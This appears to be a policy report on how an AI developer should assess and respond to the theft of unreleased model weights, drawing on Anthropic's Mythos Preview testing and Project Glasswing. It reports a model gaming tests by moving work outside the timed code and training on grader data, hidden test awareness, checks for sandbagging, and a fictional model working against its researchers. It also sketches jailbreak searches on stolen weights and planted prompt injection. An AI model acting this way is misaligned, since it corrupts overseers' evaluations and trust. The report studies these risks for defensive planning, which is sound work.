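Elicitation, the search for the most a model can do, takes weeks or months, and it can raise a score more than a new model does. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up a small program that runs on AI chips. Opus 4.6 made the program 190 times as fast with the standard harness and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Mythos Preview, a newer model, reached 399 times with the standard harness. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours, so the experimental harness took the same Opus 4.6 weights from just below the eight-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark.

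Similarly, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games by changing two settings. But gains in one test don't always carry over to another. Anthropic tuned its prompts to help Mythos Preview avoid detection in one test of covert sabotage, but the same prompts made it worse at avoiding detection in a second test. A developer therefore can't safely apply one multiplier to every skill.

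The damage also depends on how much computing power the thief has. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview's hacking kept improving up to their limit on output, so they treated their results as a lower bound. A thief with plenty of chips could exceed that limit.

Hasty testing can also produce scores that are too high. In one task, Mythos Preview moved its calculations outside the timed part of the program. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic checked for such cheating and threw out those runs, but a company trying to finish in two days might count them.

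### When a model notices the test

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test in 7.6% of its turns in simulated conversations, compared with about 0.3% in real coding sessions. In most of the simulated cases, the model didn't mention the suspicion. An earlier version cooperated more with misuse when researchers suppressed this awareness, though its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. Ordinary tests may therefore make a stolen model look somewhat safer than it is.

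Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be worse for a damage assessment because it would hide dangerous skills. Anthropic looked for sandbagging by having another model screen 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities. Researchers then read the 20 transcripts it flagged and found one possible case. The tested model had obtained the correct answers but submitted a less accurate result, because a perfect score might have looked like cheating. It does not seem to have been trying to appear less capable.

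This is decent evidence that sandbagging was rare in Mythos Preview, although the screening model was weaker and could have missed subtle cases. It is of little use to a developer whose stolen model was experimental and had not been screened.

### What testing revealed about Mythos Preview

When staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic knew it was probably very capable in general, but the 24-hour review had looked mainly for misbehaviour. If somebody had stolen the model that day, Anthropic could probably have said it was the company's best, but not how dangerous it was as a hacking tool.

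Six weeks of testing showed much of what the model could do. Anthropic gave it 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences switched off. The model used four flaws to take control of the program, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Outside testers reported that an early snapshot had completed a simulated attack on a company network, which they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had done this. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model failed in a second simulation, of an attack on industrial control systems.

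That failure may not have lasted long. In June, Epoch AI noted that the April version completed a simulation called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. If this was the same exercise, as seems likely, an assessor who relied on the early result would soon have been wrong about the model's limits.

Outside analysts still disagreed after the announcement, partly because Anthropic had published its successes without the full results. In April, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, pointed out that outsiders could not tell how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic had said that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of a sample of 198 findings, but this left out the false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. The essay also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many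 of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months later and traced much of the dispute to people comparing different things. Some had tested the weaker early checkpoint. Others had used benchmarks on which both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum, which hid the gap between them. People also treated finding flaws and writing programs that exploit them as the same skill.

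Epoch AI found a clear and large improvement in writing exploits but was unsure about the improvement in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so the rise might reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

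By then, about 50 organisations had access to the model and Anthropic had published a system card of more than 240 pages. If an important part of the question was still open even then, a developer with a week to assess a theft should expect its estimate of the damage to span a wide range.

### A worked example

Suppose a company discovers that somebody has copied a finished but untested model. The company quickly tests its own copy with a plain harness, and the model completes 10% of a set of simulated break-ins. The company checks that the model didn't cheat and takes 10% as its lower estimate of the model's success rate.

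For the upper estimate, the company looks at its previous model, which scored 4% in the same quick test and 20% after two months of elicitation. It uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because multiplying percentages can produce results above 100%. The previous model's odds rose sixfold, since (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.04 ÷ 0.96) = 6. The stolen model's odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.11. Six times that is about 0.67, which corresponds to a success rate of 40%.

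Real companies have defenders, so suppose only one in ten of these successes would also work against them. A thief who attacks 1,000 companies would then break into 10 by the lower estimate and 40 by the upper one. At an average loss of $5 million per break-in, the damage would be $50 million or $200 million.

The table shows three protective steps, taken in order, so that each one can prevent only the damage left by the steps before it.

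| Step | Cost | Share of remaining damage prevented | Saving by the lower estimate | Saving by the upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privately warn software makers and likely targets | $1 million | 10% | $5 million | $20 million |
| Use the retained copy to find and fix flaws in common software | $15 million | 40% | $18 million | $72 million |
| Ask companies to take exposed services offline for a few days | $40 million | 50% | $13.5 million | $54 million |

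The warnings and repairs are worthwhile under both estimates, so the company can start them without waiting for more tests. The shutdown is worthwhile only under the upper estimate. If p is the chance that the upper estimate is right, the expected saving from a shutdown is 13.5 + 40.5p million dollars, which exceeds the $40 million cost only when p is above about 65%. The company should concentrate its next tests on whether the model can get close to 40%. The company can't test for long, because a shutdown prevents less damage once the attacks have begun.

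All of these figures are invented, and average losses are a poor guide to rare disasters. If the upper estimate included real help with a biological weapon, even a small chance that it was right might justify a costly precaution.

### When a developer has to report a theft

California and New York require a developer to report a theft of model weights as a safety incident only if somebody gets hurt, but the EU's Code of Practice requires a report even if nobody does, at least for serious breaches.

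| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Is theft without injury reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Yes, within five days, if the breach is serious |

California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines unauthorised access to weights or their removal as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same condition for New York. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

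Earlier versions of both states' rules were stricter. The forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments to the California bill added the injury condition. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor first signed covered weight thefts that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. Legislators later replaced that text with one much closer to California's.

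Delaney and colleagues give the range of reporting deadlines in the EU Code, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example of such a breach and does not require that anyone was injured. But like the Code's other duties, this one binds only signatories and may not cover a model that has never been on the market.

A developer could therefore have its best unreleased model stolen and not have to file an incident report with California until somebody was injured, and by then it might be impossible to connect the injury to the theft. This is a serious gap, because the agencies best able to find out who has the model might not know about the theft. A company can partly close the gap by promising in its published framework to report every theft of weights. That promise would be binding, because both states require large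 developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report any unauthorised access to model weights within 72 hours, whether or not it caused harm, according to the forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. Three days is enough for quick tests but not for fully eliciting the stolen model's capabilities, so a developer's first report could give only a rough range for them.

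## What should a developer do after its unreleased model is stolen?

In most cases the developer should give the model to defenders immediately, withhold it from the public for now, and pause work on its successor until it has shut the thief out of its systems. Withholding the model still keeps it from people who could not have stolen it. The main exception is when the thief publishes the weights, because anyone with enough hardware can then use the model whatever the developer does.

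### The five choices

**Withholding the model** limits the damage if the thief is one small group. Many criminals who could not steal a frontier model would misuse one if they could buy access, and the thief may not get the stolen copy running. But defenders then go without a tool that at least one attacker has. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something as good, and that these may be mostly defenders. Withholding it from everyone is right mainly when defenders could do little with it. That is more likely with biological weapons than with hacking, because defences against biological threats take longer to develop and deploy (*Closing the AI Security Gap*).

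**Giving the model to defenders first** lets the people who maintain important software find and fix flaws before the thief exploits them. But each new partner is another place where access can leak, the developer has to choose whom to protect, and a list of flaws is little use to people with no time to fix them. This choice is right when the model's main danger is hacking and the recipients can fix what they find.

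**Releasing the model to everyone** can mean selling access or publishing the weights. A company that sells access keeps its filters and can withdraw the model later, but it cannot take back published weights. Either release helps small organisations that no developer would pick as partners, but it also helps criminals who had no model of this quality before. Selling access makes sense once the stolen weights are public or a competitor is about to sell a model as good.

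**Speeding up the successor** makes the stolen model obsolete sooner. A stronger model might also find flaws that the stolen one misses. However, a thief who still has access can steal the successor too, and rushing leaves less time for safety testing. The developer should speed up only after moving the work somewhere the thief can't reach.

**Pausing until security is repaired** stops the loss from growing if the developer also takes existing checkpoints offline, but the thief and other competitors keep working during the pause. How long it lasts depends on what counts as repaired. Finding and closing the thief's route might take weeks, but protection that could stop a state's next attempt might take half a year or more, because leading companies are at roughly SL3. A pause is nearly always right until the route is closed. A longer one is justified if the successor would be much more dangerous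 than the stolen model.

### How the thief changes the choice

| Thief | Who gets the model | What to do about the successor |
|---|---|---|
| A state that keeps the model secret | Defenders, as soon as possible; not the public yet | Pause until the route is closed, then continue in a more secure cluster |
| A rival company that builds on it | Defenders if it has dangerous skills; paying customers early if it is safe to sell | Pause briefly, then speed up if the new work is secure |
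| A leaker who publishes the weights | Defenders immediately, then the public through a service with safeguards | Pause until the developer knows how the leak happened |

A state that keeps the model secret probably wants it for spying, military work or research. Putting the model on sale would not reduce what the state can do, but it would help other attackers. Commey gives a formula for the case in which a state already has an equivalent model, comparing strict control with publishing the weights with safeguards. Publishing changes overall welfare by

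(b + h − m) / ρ − I

where h is the yearly harm that defenders prevent by having the model, b is the other yearly benefits, m is the yearly harm from additional misuse, ρ is the rate at which future years count for less, and I is the one-time cost of a release that nobody can reverse.

Suppose h is 5, b is 1, m is 4, I is 3 and ρ is 0.35, in arbitrary units. The result is 2 ÷ 0.35 − 3, or about 2.7, so publishing is better. If m is 5.5, the result is about −1.6, so control is better. The state's own use of the model is the same either way, so the formula omits it and the decision depends on other people's use.

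The formula leaves out the option of giving the model only to selected defenders, which could provide much of h with little of m. Commey includes that option in a larger computer model, where defenders get the weights before the public. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, defenders first in 31.3%, strict control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they do show that no policy is best under every reasonable assumption.

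If the thief is a rival company, the main threat is to the developer's lead and income. The rival can sell the model cheaply, since it did not pay for the training, or use it to build a better one. The developer may therefore want to sell the model first. Lawsuits and sanctions are also more useful against a company with customers abroad than against an intelligence service.

If a leaker publishes the weights, defenders can download them too, but many companies would not want to handle stolen files. The developer can give them a lawful way to use the model by offering it through an official service. It has less reason to publish the weights itself, because that would weaken its grounds for asking websites to remove copies.

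The developer may not know for months who the thief is, and a state or rival could later leak or sell its copy. The safest first steps are helping defenders and closing the route the thief used, because both make sense whoever the thief is. Publishing the weights can wait, since the developer can't undo it.

### Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the closest working example of giving a model to defenders first, though it was not a response to a theft. Anthropic began a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 so that owners of important software would have it before rival AI developers built models as good at hacking. Axios named 11 participants, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation.

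In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet security requirements first. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described another way to expand access, in which security products run the successor model in the background and give users only the results, such as a suggested patch or an alert. This lets many more organisations benefit without letting them steer the model towards an attack.

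#### Results

*Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

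Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was slower to improve. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 by 22 May. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Businesses, which didn't have to persuade outside volunteers to make repairs, fixed their own code much faster. In three weeks they patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, a scanning tool that at the time ran on a weaker public model.

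#### Criticisms

Few fixes had been confirmed by November. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, gives the figures in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between early September and 2 November, Anthropic's total count of findings grew by almost 12,000, to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed in its public ledger rose by only 15, to 217. Anthropic had reported about 5,100 of the findings to maintainers, according to the breakdown in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so about 4% of the reported findings had been marked as fixed.

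These figures make the project look worse than it is. Anthropic (2026) notes that its ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products. The 37,966 findings also include every suspected flaw that nobody has checked. The count of fixes may be incomplete too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches when its ledger showed 202. Even 421 is small compared with the number of reports.

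Many findings were also less serious than Claude had judged. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. According to Poireault, he rejected 19 and rated six as low severity, and the other nine were still open.

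VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. It took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger, but the evidence is weak because the project aims to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them.

Bruce Schneier and David Lie object to a private company deciding whose systems to defend first. In an essay on Schneier on Security, they warned that the first partners left out specialised fields such as medical devices and industrial controls, where an attacker with expert knowledge could use the model very effectively. The June expansion partly addressed this. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also on Schneier on Security, later criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic says that publishing unpatched flaws would put users at risk. That is a fair reason, but withholding the details makes its claims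 hard to check.

The main lesson for a developer responding to theft is that flaws take longer to fix than to find. By October Anthropic had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 suspected flaws, and it blamed a shortage of human reviewers. It would be better to send defenders the most dangerous confirmed flaws first, with suggested patches and money for the maintainers, since thousands more reports would not help much. The developer should also keep its list of unfixed flaws well away from the network the thief entered, because the list would save the thief a lot of work.

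### What a head start saves

Suppose the thief needs four weeks to get the stolen model running, and defenders need ten weeks with the same model to find and fix the software flaws it reveals. If defenders start on the day of the theft, the thief can attack unfixed flaws for six weeks, from week 4 to week 10. Each week earlier that defenders get access shortens that period by a week.

The last column of the table shows how long the thief can exploit the average flaw if defenders fix flaws at a steady pace.

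| When defenders get the model | When they finish | Weeks with some flaws exposed | Average exposure per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before the theft | Week 4 | 0 | 0 weeks |
| Three weeks before | Week 7 | 3 | 0.5 weeks |
| On the day of the theft | Week 10 | 6 | 1.8 weeks |
| Three weeks after | Week 13 | 9 | 4.1 weeks |
| Six weeks after | Week 16 | 12 | 7 weeks |

The last row resembles what would have happened if somebody had stolen Mythos Preview on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using it, and most defenders had still received access only six weeks later. A developer that waits until it discovers a theft to negotiate with partners could easily lose that much time.

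Ten weeks is realistic for one well-handled flaw. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and the industry normally gives users about 45 more days to install a patch before anyone publishes the details. These two steps take between eight and nine weeks, plus time to find and check the flaw. Ten weeks is too optimistic for open-source software as a whole, given how few repairs the ledger showed after seven months.

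Real delays also vary. Commey derives the chance that defenders finish before an attacker gets an equivalent model, assuming that each side's chance of finishing, if it hasn't already, is the same every week. If public release is a long way off, the chance is μ / (μ + λ), where μ and λ are the weekly rates at which defenders and the attacker finish. If defenders take ten weeks on average and the attacker takes four, the rates are 0.1 and 0.25, and defenders have a 29% chance of finishing first. A six-week head start raises this to about 61% (1 − 0.71 × e^−0.6). The same head start would remove all the exposure if the times were fixed at ten and four weeks, but because they vary, a developer should not assume that six weeks will be enough.

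### The pull to accelerate

A theft shrinks the developer's lead, which may tempt it to race ahead. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast written as a story, explores this through a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain has decided not to release its model Agent-2, partly because the model is dangerous and partly because the company wants to use it for AI research. China steals the weights in February 2027.

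The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team to prevent another theft. The President also authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already isolated much of its computing. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret after the model is stolen and uses thousands of copies to develop Agent-3. By August, DeepCent has trained the stolen model further, but it is two months behind and advancing at half OpenBrain's pace because it has fewer chips. In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the next model, Agent-4, is working against them, and they ask the company to stop using it. Opponents reply that a pause could give China the lead.

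In this scenario, the theft helps keep the thief close enough behind the developer that a pause looks reckless seven months later. The forecast has two endings and favors the choice to slow down, though it doesn't endorse everything in that ending. The scenario is not evidence of what a real company would do, but the incentives are plausible.

AI 2027 also suggests why a government might oppose helping defenders. In the story, the Department of Defense values Agent-2 as a cyberwarfare weapon. Once defenders repair a flaw, the government's own hackers can no longer use it. But after a theft, the thief can use the model to look for the same flaws, so leaving them unrepaired becomes more dangerous.

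Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic would probably have had to pause after a theft, because the theft would have been strong evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The 2026 policy would probably not require a pause, because both of its remaining commitments to delay depend on evidence about competitors. The pressure to race is strongest when a rival has stolen a model able to automate AI research. Neither commitment is likely to apply then, because Anthropic can no longer show that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the thief is unlikely to prove that it has contained the risk.

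In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. A thief outside any agreement could keep going, which weakens the case for slowing down after a theft. But if the thief can steal again, faster progress by the developer also helps the thief advance faster. Securing the next model first protects the developer's lead more than finishing it a few weeks sooner.

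OpenAI paused after its security incidents, and Anthropic postponed pre-training for six weeks, so companies do sometimes stop while competitors continue. But neither company had just lost its best model to a competitor, so these cases are only modest evidence of how they would respond to a theft.

### Releasing a model that an enemy can study

If the developer later sells access to the stolen model, whoever has the weights may already know its weaknesses. People who try to get around a public model's refusals normally have to send it requests, and the developer can notice repeated attempts and close their accounts. Someone with the weights can make millions of attempts in private, examine the model's internal activity, and then use what works against the developer's service.

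The risk is greatest for agents that read outside material, such as emails or web pages. A thief could find wording that reliably misleads the model and plant it where a customer's agent will read it. Keeping the model off the market doesn't remove this risk if the developer still uses it internally. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain relies on Agent-2 to help supervise Agent-3 even after China has stolen a copy of Agent-2.

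The developer can search its own copy of the model for the weaknesses a thief could find in the stolen one, and train the model further to remove them. The thief would then have to test the changed version through the public service, where the developer can watch for attacks. It is unclear how much retraining would be enough. Misuse filters outside the weights give better protection if the thief did not steal them too, and the developer can replace them without retraining the model. The developer can also limit what agents may do without a person's approval, starting with its own agents.

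If the developer can't make the stolen model safe to sell, it could skip that release and sell the successor instead. This is the best argument for speeding up development, but a successor built from the same base model may share many of the stolen model's weaknesses.

### What to decide beforehand

A developer can make many of these decisions before any theft:

- Who can shut down training and disconnect the cluster at night or over a weekend, and which tests must show that the intruder is gone before work restarts.
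- Which defenders get the model first, with contracts signed, security checks finished and access already tested.
- Where staff will store clean copies of the weights and keep working if the main cluster is unsafe.
- Who will pay for reviewing and repairing flaws, including in software that volunteers maintain.
- Which choice is the default for each kind of thief, and what evidence would change it.

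Preparing the list of defenders in advance probably saves the most time. If vetting and contracts take three weeks, completing them beforehand cuts the exposed period in the timing example from nine weeks to six. Giving defenders the model as soon as internal use begins could save more, but more people could then leak access.

Developers can't settle everything in advance. They won't know who the thief will be, and a new model may have skills they didn't plan for. A government may also overrule them. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive ordering that all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be suspended, according to a notice from Anthropic. A developer whose plan relies on giving foreign defenders access should therefore get the government's agreement beforehand.

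It is unclear whether any laboratory has published a plan for responding to the theft of its weights. The best-known commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic cover how to protect models and when to delay development. A developer could publish an outline of its response plan, including who decides and when it would pause, while keeping the names of contacts and technical details private. A public promise to pause, made before a theft, would be harder to abandon when a rival has just caught up.
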